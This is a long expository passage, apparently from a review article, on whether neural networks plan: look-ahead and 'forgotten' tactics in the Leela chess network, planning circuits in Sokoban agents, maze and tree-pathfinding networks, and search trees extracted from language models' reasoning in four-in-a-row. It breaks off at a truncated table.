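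Jenner and p.b. ended up closer than the titles of their work suggest. Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. Similarly, p.b. considered the results compatible with a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps. They still disagreed about whether the problems rule out a substantial role for calculation. Jenner thought the problems were too unusual to do so, but couldn't name an experiment for which the two would clearly predict different results.

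One of p.b.'s suggestions comes close. It involves training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate, but removing one tactical theme from the mate-prediction training data only. A network that looks ahead could calculate the moves it had learned for that theme and find that they end in mate, whereas one that relies on patterns would play the right moves without predicting the mate. Jenner expected that, for a narrow theme, a network would pass this test even without looking ahead, because both outputs would share most of their calculations.

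### Where the correct lines came from

None of these studies used a tablebase. Lichess generated its puzzles from real games with Stockfish 12, which examined 40 million positions for each puzzle (*New Puzzles are here!*). Lichess aimed for a single clear solution, but a search of that size usually produces a very good estimate rather than a proof. Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* describes an advantage worth two pawns or more as decisive, but some positions with such an advantage are draws with perfect play. In others, a move that Stockfish ranks lower might also win, only more slowly.

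The annotated replies are even less certain. A commenter in the Lichess forum thread *Puzzles* notes that when several moves are close, the engine's choice can depend on its version, its search depth and even how it divides the work between processor threads. Requiring the small network to expect the reply removes many doubtful cases, but it changes the question from which move is best to which is most obvious.

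Forced mates are the exception, because a position is won if every legal defence leads to checkmate, whatever an engine's evaluation. In the knight puzzle, we can prove that knight to g6 wins by confirming that Black's only legal reply is to take the knight and that the rook then gives mate. This doesn't rule out other winning first moves, since a different move might lead to a much longer mate. There may also be several mating moves at the end of a line, and the annotation gives only one.

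About 31 per cent of the puzzles in the whole Lichess database end in checkmate, though the share among the 22,500 may differ. Cruz's separate results for mates are therefore a useful check on the engine's verdicts. L12H12 had its largest effect in the mate puzzles, where the win is certain, so mistaken evaluations can't explain that finding.

An error in the engine's verdict matters less when the claim is only that Leela represents its own likely next move. The puzzles were limited to those in which Leela gave the annotated move a probability of at least 50 per cent in each of the solver's positions, so the annotated line is a good guide to what Leela would play, even if it isn't perfect play. The experiments can therefore support that claim without proof that the move is best. A claim that Leela represents the *optimal* line does need that proof, which a tablebase could supply for positions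 with few pieces.

The selection of puzzles limits the conclusions more tightly. One convincing group of positions is enough to show that look-ahead happens, but not how often. In a comment on the work, Jenner said that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. The puzzles that remain after filtering also may not require look-ahead. The filter removes those that a network with 390,000 parameters can solve, but Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and could store far more detailed patterns.

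The team kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so the results also can't establish that representing the later move is what separates success from failure. Testing that would require looking for the same information in the puzzles Leela misses. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela solves some of those puzzles in its middle layers.

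## Can a network compute the right move and not play it?

A network that looks ahead doesn't necessarily play the move its look-ahead favors. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, read a move choice from every layer of Leela's policy network. Their 2026 revision, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examines in detail the puzzles that the network solved at an earlier layer but got wrong in its final output.

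### Reading a move from every layer

The logit lens needs some adjustment for Leela because the network rescales its activations at every layer, so activations taken from the middle are not in the form that the output stage normally receives. Barez and colleagues describe this mismatch as a critical limitation of the simple method. Sandmann and colleagues ran the network to the end, but set everything that the later layers would add to zero and kept only their rescaling. The output stage then gave a probability for each legal move. This method has no trained parts, whereas a decoder trained to imitate the final output would tend to hide the disagreements they wanted to study.

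The layers are numbered 0 to 14, and later layers play better chess. In a tournament between the readouts, the rating rose from 609 after layer 0 to 1117 after layer 11, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. Progress is much less steady in single positions. The table follows two puzzles with Black to move. In the first, which resembles the knight puzzle with the colours reversed, a knight sacrifice on g3 leads to mate by the rook on h6. In the second, the queen captures on f1 with check and forces mate in two.

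| Readout | Knight to g3 | Top move | Queen takes f1 | Top move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 0 | 0.1% | queen takes e5 | 45.7% | queen takes f1 |
| After layer 6 | 26.7% | knight to g3 | 47.9% | queen takes f1 |
| After layer 9 | 19.0% | queen to g1 | 56.1% | queen takes f1 |
| After layer 12 | 28.0% | rook to h6 | 88.3% | queen takes f1 |
| After layer 13 | 49.2% | knight to g3 | 30.6% | queen takes f1 |
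| Final output | 87.6% | knight to g3 | 5.8% | queen to c8 |

In the second puzzle, the probability of the winning capture falls from 88.3 to 5.8 per cent within two layers. Leela retreats its queen to c8 instead, and Stockfish rates the resulting position as worse for Black by almost five pawns.

### Forgotten puzzles

A *forgotten puzzle* is one in which the correct first move ranks highest at some intermediate layer but not in the output. To collect them, Sandmann and colleagues filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner's team had. They kept only puzzles where Leela gave more than 50 per cent probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that Leela could compute the whole line from the start, because a mate is easier to find after the sacrifice than before it. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and,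 using the same filter, 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

Some of Leela's answers to the forgotten puzzles might only be slower wins. The solutions of 45.6 per cent of the puzzles end in checkmate, a larger share than in the Lichess database as a whole. Stockfish graded every legal move, and on average Leela assigned 16.9 per cent of its probability to the solution and only 0.7 per cent to other winning moves. The rest went to moves that draw, lose or leave the game roughly balanced. So Leela is rarely just choosing another way to win, although no tablebase has confirmed Stockfish's grades.

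The researchers repeated the original look-ahead tests and found similar patterns in both sets. When they patched activations from an altered board, the landing squares of the solver's first and later moves mattered far more than other squares. Cutting the connection from the ply-3 square to the ply-1 square in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In 61.6 per cent of them, this connection mattered more than all the head's other connections together. A probe for the later move reached 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. The puzzles themselves probably explain part of that gap, because probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten set.

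The value network preferred the position after the correct move in 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the experimenter has already played the move on the board. The value network gave Leela an average winning chance of only 21.6 per cent in the puzzle position itself, and 75.6 per cent after the solution move.

The low figure makes sense if the value network predicts how games go when Leela chooses the moves. Its estimate for a position s should then be close to the average over the policy network's own choices,

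V(s) = sum over m of π(m) V(s, m),

where π(m) is the probability of move m and V(s, m) is the player's expected result after it. Calculated this way, the winning chance in the forgotten puzzles is 23.0 per cent, close to the direct estimate. This weakens the objection that p.b. drew from Leela's low predicted chances in composed mates. A low prediction may mean only that the policy network gives the winning move little probability, whether or not the network has represented the line.

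### A preference for safe play

The solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, but Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent of them. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour cautious moves strongly enough to override the winning line.

They measured caution with the hand-written scoring terms of Stockfish 8, a version from 2016. Each term puts a number on one feature of a position, such as the safety of the king or the threats against a player's pieces. For each layer, they calculated how much a term c would change on average if that layer chose the move:

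preference = sum over m of π(m) (c(after m) − c(before)).

Across 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opposing king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers changed the activations directly, which is called *steering*. They used the same kind of ordinary game positions to calculate the direction in which a change in the activations most increases the final preference for a term, then moved the activations along or against it. The best setting, chosen on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, weakened Leela's preference for reducing the opponent's threats after layer 13. It recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that appeared in both sets.

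Steering along random directions helped much less. Steering might still help only because it makes Leela capture and check more often, which is useful in puzzles. To test this, the researchers measured how well each of Stockfish's terms separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidates. Terms that separated them better also tended to steer better, but three of the four safety-related terms steered better than expected from this trend.

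The recovery rate still overstates how many solutions the network had already computed. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same setting solved 519 puzzles that Leela had missed and lost 129 that it had solved. It recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that only about 450 puzzles were forgotten, so the steering gained almost as many solutions from puzzles that no layer had solved as from forgotten ones. Some of its benefit must come from making the network more aggressive in positions where aggression wins.

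### What training would have asked for

Leela's policy network learns from the results of a search. If that search also avoided these sacrifices, the network would be accurately reproducing what it was trained on, and the training objective would be at fault.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to generate Leela's training data. The correct move received 93.1 per cent of the visits on average, and it received the most visits in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the objective would have rewarded that move. The failure is therefore the network's own, because its output is wrong by the standard used to train it.

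The final layer usually brings the policy closer to the search result. The readout after layer 13 was closer to that result than the final output was in only 7.3 per cent of solved puzzles, but in 77.5 per cent of forgotten ones. This would fit a learned bias towards cautious moves that improves play in ordinary games but carries over to positions where caution is wrong. The puzzle positions probably never occurred in training.

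However, the finished network guided these searches. A weaker network guided the searches earlier in training, and they may have missed more sacrifices of this kind. Some of the network's caution could come from training on those earlier searches, even though the objective would now correct it.

### Did the network really compute the move?

A layer can rank the right move highest without having computed why that move wins. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that the top predictions from language models' early layers are hard to trust.

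The capture on f1, for example, already ranks highest after layer 0, but at that point four captures by the queen share 98 per cent of the probability, and the other three lose badly. A crude rule that favours captures by the queen would produce the same readout. Nearly all the solutions are forcing moves, so such a rule will sometimes favour the right move, and this could happen at any of the fourteen intermediate layers. By layer 12, the correct capture has 88.3 per cent and the other three have less than 6 per cent between them, so some computation has distinguished the winning capture from the losing ones.

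Hindsight also makes the intermediate answers look better than they are. In the knight puzzle from the table, the top move after layer 9 is a queen check on g1 that loses the queen, and nobody would call that a solution the network later discarded. Experimenters can tell which intermediate answers to believe only because they already know the correct move.

Sandmann and colleagues ran two controls in addition to the readout. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the ply-3 square damaged the correct move more than the same patch did on 95 per cent of random squares. By this test, look-ahead was present in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching.

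They then tested whether the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead. In 2,068 puzzles, look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked highest after layer 13. Cutting the one connection in L12H12 removed the move from the top in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut all the head's other connections. A head in the next layer, L13H3, partly makes up for the loss. Cutting the corresponding connection in both heads removed the correct move from the top in 44.4 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 7.5 per cent when they cut each head's strongest other connection.

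Information about the later move can reach the output by other routes, so these percentages are lower bounds. They are good evidence that many intermediate solutions depend on the later square. The evidence is weaker for the full set of 8,648, because in more than half of them the correct move had already lost its lead by layer 13, the layer tested. The dispute about look-ahead and learned patterns also applies to these puzzles.

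The researchers found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but ran causal tests on only one network. They can't say exactly how the preference for safe play overrides the winning line, and Stockfish's terms may not match the features that Leela uses. All of these networks apply their rescaling in the same way, so the results don't separate the effects of chess from those of the network's design.

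### Two mistakes an auditor could make

An auditor who had found Leela's look-ahead mechanism and described it correctly still could not always predict Leela's move from it. In the forgotten puzzles where the mechanism supports the solution, Leela plays a different move. Something else in the network can outweigh a mechanism that affects the output, so the auditor also needs to know what works against the mechanism and how often it outweighs it.

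An auditor who looked only at the moves could make the opposite mistake and conclude that Leela can't compute these tactics. In some tablebase tests, Leela's error rate was highest in uncommon kinds of position, but a network that computes the right move and overrides it in unfamiliar positions could make those errors too. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses layer-by-layer readouts to look for a similar loss of correct answers when language models count letters.

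The result also depends on whether the auditor tests the network alone or the complete engine. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela with its normal external search on the forgotten puzzles, guiding the search with either the final output or the readout after layer 13.

| Positions searched | Solved, guided by the final output | Solved, guided by layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
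| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With 2,048 positions, the engine solves almost every puzzle, so the network's fault barely affects the results. This recovery isn't further proof that the policy network had found the line, because the search tries the sacrifice itself and the value network then rates the resulting position as good. The layer 13 column is more informative at small budgets. With eight positions, the engine solves 75.3 per cent of the puzzles when layer 13 guides it, and the final layer's changes reduce that by more than a fifth of the whole set.

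## How fully can a learned planner be taken apart?

Researchers have traced only a few of the mechanisms in Leela's chess network. They have got much further with a far smaller network that plays Sokoban and has about 1.3 million parameters. In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets, one box at a time. Since the player can't pull boxes, one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

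The levels in these studies have four boxes and an 8×8 playing area. A solution is easy to check, because every box must end up on a target, but finding the shortest one requires a solver. A* takes between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network's design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the three layers run three times, and the memory carries over to the next move. Guez and colleagues gave the network no search code and no model of the rules. It learned by trial and error, from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

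Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from limited data and improve when it has more time. The DRC did all three. For instance, it had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. The researchers also made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing. These *thinking steps* improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network, without the grid-shaped memory, did not improve. This is good evidence that the DRC spreads a useful calculation over many steps, but the calculation needn't be a search.

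### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC network for their 2024 study and found the same effect. Six thinking steps let it solve an extra 4.7 per cent of levels, and the gain shrank slightly as the number of steps rose to 16. In one level, the network without thinking steps pushes a box one square to the right before going to place a second box, and by then it can no longer get a third onto its target. With thinking steps, it places the second box first and solves the level. In another level, a long delay hurts: the network finds a solution when it gets up to 16 extra steps, but no longer does once it gets 32.

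Here the solver was useful for measuring difficulty. Levels that took the network more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of thinking steps a level needed and the number of positions A* had to explore, which suggests that the network and A* don't work through a level in the same way.

The network also sometimes "paces", walking in a circle without touching a box, even though training deducted a small reward for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles on the medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers instead replaced each cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the network made exactly the same moves for at least the next 30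 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. A comparison network without memory almost never paced, since it would have kept circling forever.

They conclude that the network learned to pace because pacing gives it more time to compute. The substitution experiment supports this well, since standing still had much the same effect as walking in a circle. However, a probe of the network's activations could barely detect whether the agent was in a cycle. Training may have favoured harmless movements until a plan was ready, without the network representing that it was waiting.

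### Reading the plan and editing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in another DRC agent. They trained probes to read two facts about each square of the board: from which direction, if any, the agent would step onto it again, and in which direction, if any, the agent would push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

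A probe given only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for a square predicted both facts far better than a probe given the board itself. Adding the numbers for the eight surrounding squares barely helped. Each position in the network's memory therefore seems to store what will happen on the matching square.

Together, the predicted box pushes form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues designed levels to watch these routes develop. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few rounds of computation, it replaced this route with a longer one that left the corridor open. In another level, it planned to push two boxes to the same target, then changed one of the routes to lead to a different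 target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the network formed a new one.

Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel *bidirectional search*, which works from the start and the goal at the same time until the two searches meet. The comparison fits the examples, but it is based on observing how the plans change, and a set of learned corrections could produce the same changes.

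The researchers' main causal experiment tested whether the agent acts on the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Each probe supplies a direction in the network's activations for each of its five values. The researchers added the direction for "never" to every square on the short route and the direction for the right move to one square at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

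| Layer edited | Agent takes its long route | Same, random edit | Box takes its long route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success of the random edits varied widely between directions, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but it is large, especially in the last layer. The edits also specified only the start of the long route, and the network had to supply the rest. This makes it unlikely that the probes were reading information the network doesn't use to choose moves.

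Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found a limit to this kind of control. They could redirect a box, but they could not make the network push one against a wall where it would obviously be stuck. When they laid out a roundabout route and then stopped editing, the network soon replaced it with a route that had fewer turns, so something in the network was evidently still revising the plan.

### How the weights build a route

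Probes can read the plan at each moment, but they don't explain how one plan turns into the next. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the explanation in the weights of the 2024 network. They later revised the paper and published it as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

They began by labelling the network's 96 *channels*. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board, so it works like a map. The researchers call 59 of the channels *path channels*. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will go down. Twenty of the path channels track boxes, ten track the agent, and 29 combine several directions.

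Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves about ten to fifty moves away. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and then a short-term channel stores it.

The routes grow through *kernels*, small grids of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square. Suppose a target lies below and to the right of a box, and the box can go down and then right, or right and then down. Some kernels respond to the box and the target and start a route at each end. Others extend the routes one square at a time. In simplified form, the value d(s) of the box-down channel at square s changes to

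f(a·d(above s) + b·d(below s) + c·r(left of s) − k·r(s) + g(s)),

where r is the box-right channel, g(s) is what the network detects on the board near s, and f keeps the result within fixed limits. The terms do the following:

- a·d(above s) continues a downward route from the box.
- b·d(below s) extends a downward route backward from the target.
- c·r(left of s) lets a box that arrives from the left turn down. Because c is smaller than a and b, routes tend to go straight until something stops them.
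- −k·r(s) makes "down" and "right" compete at the same square.
- g(s) is negative at walls and targets, which keeps routes from running through them.

In the example, both routes are active at first. "Down" has slightly stronger weights, so it soon suppresses "right" on the box's square, and the second route disappears. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. When they set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes remained active. The competition involves only the short-term channels, so a plan for later can coexist with a different plan for now.

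The same kernels let the network back out of a dead end. In one large level, a route growing backward from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned a corner and hit a wall. The wall produced a negative value, which the kernels passed back along the route until the first choice at the junction weakened. The plan then switched to the other branch, which connected the target to the box. When the researchers made the value at the wall positive, the plan went through the wall.

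They repeated this test on 512 levels, choosing moments when a plan's value had dropped by more than half next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the drop in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term channels. The short-term figure is harder to interpret because competition between directions also produces negative values in those channels.

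### Testing the explanation

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should do more damage than erasing that of the other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the memory in selected channels with what the network would have computed from the previous board alone, which kept the short-term calculation but removed anything built up over earlier steps. The number of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent when they did this to the 59 path channels, and by 10.5 per cent when they did it to the other 37. Part of that difference could come from the number of channels, so they also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, and the number of levels solved still fell by 41.3 per cent.

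They also edited channels to make the agent take a different move. This worked in 86.3 per cent of cases for the box channels and 53.2 per cent for the agent channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. It worked almost every time for eight channels that hold only the next move. That last result is little evidence of planning, since these channels sit just before the output and would control the move in any network that had them.

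Using the explanation to predict a repair is a more demanding test. The 2024 study replaced the network's output stage so that the network could play on larger boards, and it solved zigzag levels up to 15×15 but failed on bigger ones. The later work found that the values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer, because training on small boards had never required long routes. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 kept these values from fading, and the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25×25. But with a factor of 1.4 on a 40×40 board, the plan got stuck in a loop and the other values became chaotic.

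Four more networks, trained from different random initial weights, developed similar channels and kernels. In the original network, the winner-takes-all pattern appeared after 19 million of about two billion training steps.

The explanation is detailed but incomplete. Twenty-one channels have no clear label, though some seem to matter on difficult levels. The researchers can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes makes the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason. The researchers also studied only one network design and one game.

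### Search, value and the word "mesa-optimizer"

The wording of the claim changed between the two versions of the paper. The 2025 title refers to "learned search" and reports finding a value function, which scores how good a position or plan is. The final abstract by Taufeeque and colleagues, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, instead describes a "planning-like algorithm". It mentions only part of a model of how moves change the board, and neither search nor a value function. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, still calls the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but reports finding only "sort of a value function".

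The term "value function" is open to doubt. In the first version, it refers to the strength of the path channels, which determines which route survives. To find out what this strength measures, the researchers drew two unfinished routes directly into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each ending two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer route ended three squares short and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one.

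The network therefore doesn't compare the lengths of routes, although its training reward favoured quick solutions. It normally finds short routes because they take fewer rounds to connect. Someone who only compared its routes with A* solutions on ordinary levels, without testing the prepared routes, could easily conclude that it measures length, because the route that connects first is usually also the shortest.

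Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires both a search and an objective that the system represents. The case for search is much stronger than in 2024, when the researchers hadn't found the network holding several plans at once. Later work found that the network develops alternative routes for a box, weakens those that run into walls, and keeps one. The case for a represented objective is less clear. Channel strength favours routes that connect boxes to targets, but it doesn't account for length and applies to each box separately. Another output predicts the total reward, probably by counting the squares in the network's plan, but it comes after the routes have formed, so it can't select them.

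"Mesa-optimizer" is a reasonable description if competition between partial routes counts as scoring plans, but it is harder to justify if the definition requires the network to predict and compare the outcomes of complete plans. The label alone doesn't imply that the network is dangerous.

### The agent's moves and the best moves

The probes and channel labels in the Sokoban studies all refer to what the agent later did. Bush and colleagues could label a square only after the episode ended, based on whether the agent had pushed a box off it. Taufeeque and colleagues judged their channels by how well they predicted the agent's later moves. Neither group scored the plans they found against optimal solutions. The 2024 study had A* solutions but used them to measure level difficulty.

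This matters whenever the agent's solution isn't the best one. Suppose a box can reach its target in seven pushes but the agent takes a route with nine. A probe that finds the nine-push route is right about what the agent will do, even though a shorter solution exists. If it found the seven-push route instead, it might be reading information the network has about the level, but not the plan the agent follows. In a level that the agent fails, an accurate probe should predict the mistake.

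As with Leela, the agent's own moves are enough to test whether the network represents a plan, but not whether the plan is good. Bush and colleagues found that their probes became more accurate when the agent had thinking steps, and took this as a sign that its plans were improving. This shows only that the plan was getting closer to what the agent would do, and a network that gradually settled on a bad plan would produce the same trend. The extra levels the agent solves are separate evidence that its plans improve.

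A solver could test this directly by measuring how close the plan is to an optimal solution after each round of computation. The test would have to accept every optimal solution to a level, rather than a single A* solution, because the agent can often push boxes in a different order or along a different route without using more moves.

### Mazes and trees with only one route

Some puzzles avoid this problem because they have only one correct route. The Sokoban research grew out of a small experiment of this kind in 2023. A researcher trained a recurrent network on 9×9 mazes without loops, where exactly one path connects any two points. The network had to colour that path white and everything else black. The researcher then ran it on a 33×33 maze and looked at its output after each of 40 rounds.

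The network seemed to start at the dead ends, colouring them black and spreading the colour back along each corridor to a junction. Once all but one of the junction's branches were filled, it continued along the remaining corridor, until only the path between start and goal was white. Programmers call this method dead-end filling. It finds the right path without exploring routes from the start or comparing candidates.

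We can use the correct path to check only the final picture. The researcher inferred the method from the intermediate pictures for a single maze and did not trace it in the weights. This account of what the network does is therefore plausible, but it has much less support than the account of the Sokoban network.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) went further with a similar task. They generated random 16-node trees in which each node has at most two children. They gave a transformer a list of each tree's connections, its root and a goal at the end of one branch, and it had to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. Only one path is correct, so the training label is also the exact answer. The network, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

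This network mostly works backward from the goal, rather than following branches from the root and turning back when they don't lead to the goal. Suppose the path is 7, 3, 12, 9, where 7 is the root and 9 is the goal. The first layer joins the two ends of each connection, so the position for node 9 also records its parent, 12. The second layer looks up the goal's parent and finds 12, the third finds 3, and the fourth finds 7. Since 7 is the current node, the next move is to 3.

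*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of the same task with written-out steps, explains why this direction is easier. A node can have several children but only one parent, so moving up the tree never requires a choice. For short paths, the network therefore carries out several steps of reasoning without needing to generate alternatives and choose between them.

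Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with *causal scrubbing*, which replaces part of a network's activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. If the third layer's output only identifies the node two steps above the goal, that output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node there. When the researchers made such swaps for each layer, the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps, which is strong evidence that they had identified what each layer contributes.

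Six layers allow a climb of only five steps because the first layer joins the connections. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at positions in the input that it no longer needs, such as those for commas, and joins them to the path from the goal where they overlap. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the stored partial paths with those from another tree, the network's performance was unchanged on paths of up to four steps, hardly changed on five-step paths, and significantly worse on longer ones.

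The network also has a cruder method for long paths. Its last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children, except those with no children of their own. If the goal is still several steps away, those dead ends can't be on the path, so this rule removes some wrong answers. When only one child remains, the network makes the right move without having found a route to the goal. That move counts as correct against the answer key, just like one the network found by climbing all the way up from the goal.

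## Do solved games tell us how language models plan?

Leela's chess network and the Sokoban networks compute a move entirely in their activations. A language model also writes text, one *token* (a word or part of one) per forward pass, and each pass takes in everything written so far. Developers train many current models to write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A model can use this text as working memory, much as ordinary search code plays out lines on a board stored in memory.

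A plan could therefore exist in the text, in the activations or partly in both. Suppose a language model faces five counters in the counter-taking game. It might write out the winning line, answer "take one" straight away, or write a muddled argument and still give the right answer. An oracle would mark the move correct in all three cases.

### Search trees from written reasoning

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned language models' written reasoning into search trees and tested which parts of the trees drive the models' moves. The game was four-in-a-row, in which two players place pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns until one lines up four. Unlike in Connect Four, pieces can go on any empty cell. The game is probably much rarer than chess in the models' training data, so the models are less likely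 to play it from memory.

In a tournament of 27 models, every pair played four games. The entrants included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the 14 entrants whose full reasoning was available. These include versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which entered twice with different amounts of reasoning. Nearly all came out in 2025, so they are well behind the best models of late 2026.

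GPT-5 read 9,696 pieces of reasoning and listed every move that the text explicitly considered. If a model considered two first moves and mentioned two possible replies to one of them, the resulting tree has two branches, one of which splits in two. Models also name cells when they are only describing the board, so a simple program that collected every coordinate found 18.1 per text, while a human reader found 6.3 moves under consideration.

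To check GPT-5's work, a person built trees by hand for 140 texts. GPT-5's tree was identical to the hand-built one in 75 per cent of cases, and half of the mismatched pairs differed by at most one move. GPT-5 found 97 per cent of the first moves but 84 per cent of the moves at the fourth ply, so the deeper parts of its trees are somewhat less reliable.

Chen and colleagues define *depth* as the length of the longest line in a tree and *breadth* as the number of first moves considered. Each model's average depth ranged from 1 to 3.48 plies, with an overall mean of 1.78. Earlier researchers estimated a depth of four to six plies for human players in the same game, but they inferred it from people's moves, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

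Models that considered more first moves won more games. Depth didn't help predict the win rate after accounting for breadth, although a comparison of 14 entrants could easily miss a modest effect. GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more often when it had more room to reason. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that searching more improves play, since the network was the same both times. However, the extra room allowed more text of every kind, including more careful reading of the board, which may also have improved play.

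### What "myopic" means here

Chen and colleagues then compared several formulas for predicting a model's move from its tree. All of them use a score h(s) for each position s, which counts each side's unblocked twos, threes and fours in a row and favours pieces near the centre. The full-tree formula scores only the positions at the ends of the lines, then works backward on the assumption that each player picks the best move available. The *myopic* formula scores the position immediately after each first move and ignores everything deeper. A third formula mixes the two. When the opponent is to move, it gives a position the value

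V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ · minimum over s′ of V(s′),

where s′ runs over the positions that the text considers next. When the model itself is to move, the formula takes the maximum instead. If γ is 0 the formula is myopic, and if γ is 1 it uses the full tree.

Suppose a text covers moves A and B and one reply to each. The score is 5 after A and drops to −4 after the reply. It is 3 after B and drops to 2 after the reply. The myopic formula predicts A, and the full-tree formula predicts B.

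The myopic formula predicted the actual moves better than the full-tree formula for all 13 entrants with enough data. When only one formula picked the move the model played, it was the myopic one 1,236 times and the full-tree one 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every entrant. The models wrote out replies and counter-replies, but their choices mostly followed how good each first move looked on its own.

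A myopic player in this sense still takes its opponent into account. If the opponent has three in a row with an open end, h counts it as a threat, which it is only because of what the opponent could play next. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often. The score can therefore stand in for a ply or two of look-ahead, and the fit doesn't show whether a model recognised the pattern or computed the reply in its activations.

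The result was also less uniform when the researchers repeated the analysis using a more general way of scoring positions. The best γ was still zero for ten entrants, but it was 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.21 and 0.44 for the two versions of GPT-OSS-120B, so at least these three seem to give later positions some weight.

Another difficulty is that the full-tree formula treats the replies mentioned in the text as the only ones. A model could look myopic in this comparison if it used its deeper lines differently, for instance only to check that a move doesn't lose at once. Chen and colleagues add that a model that often misjudges distant positions may be right to put little trust in them.

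### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A formula can predict a model's move even if the model's written reasoning didn't influence that move. For three of the models, the researchers deleted selected paragraphs of the reasoning and had the model choose again from the rest, with almost no room to write more. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision. The table shows the share of turns in which the model then changed its move.

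| Also deleted | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0–2.1% | 0–2.1% | 0–2.1% |
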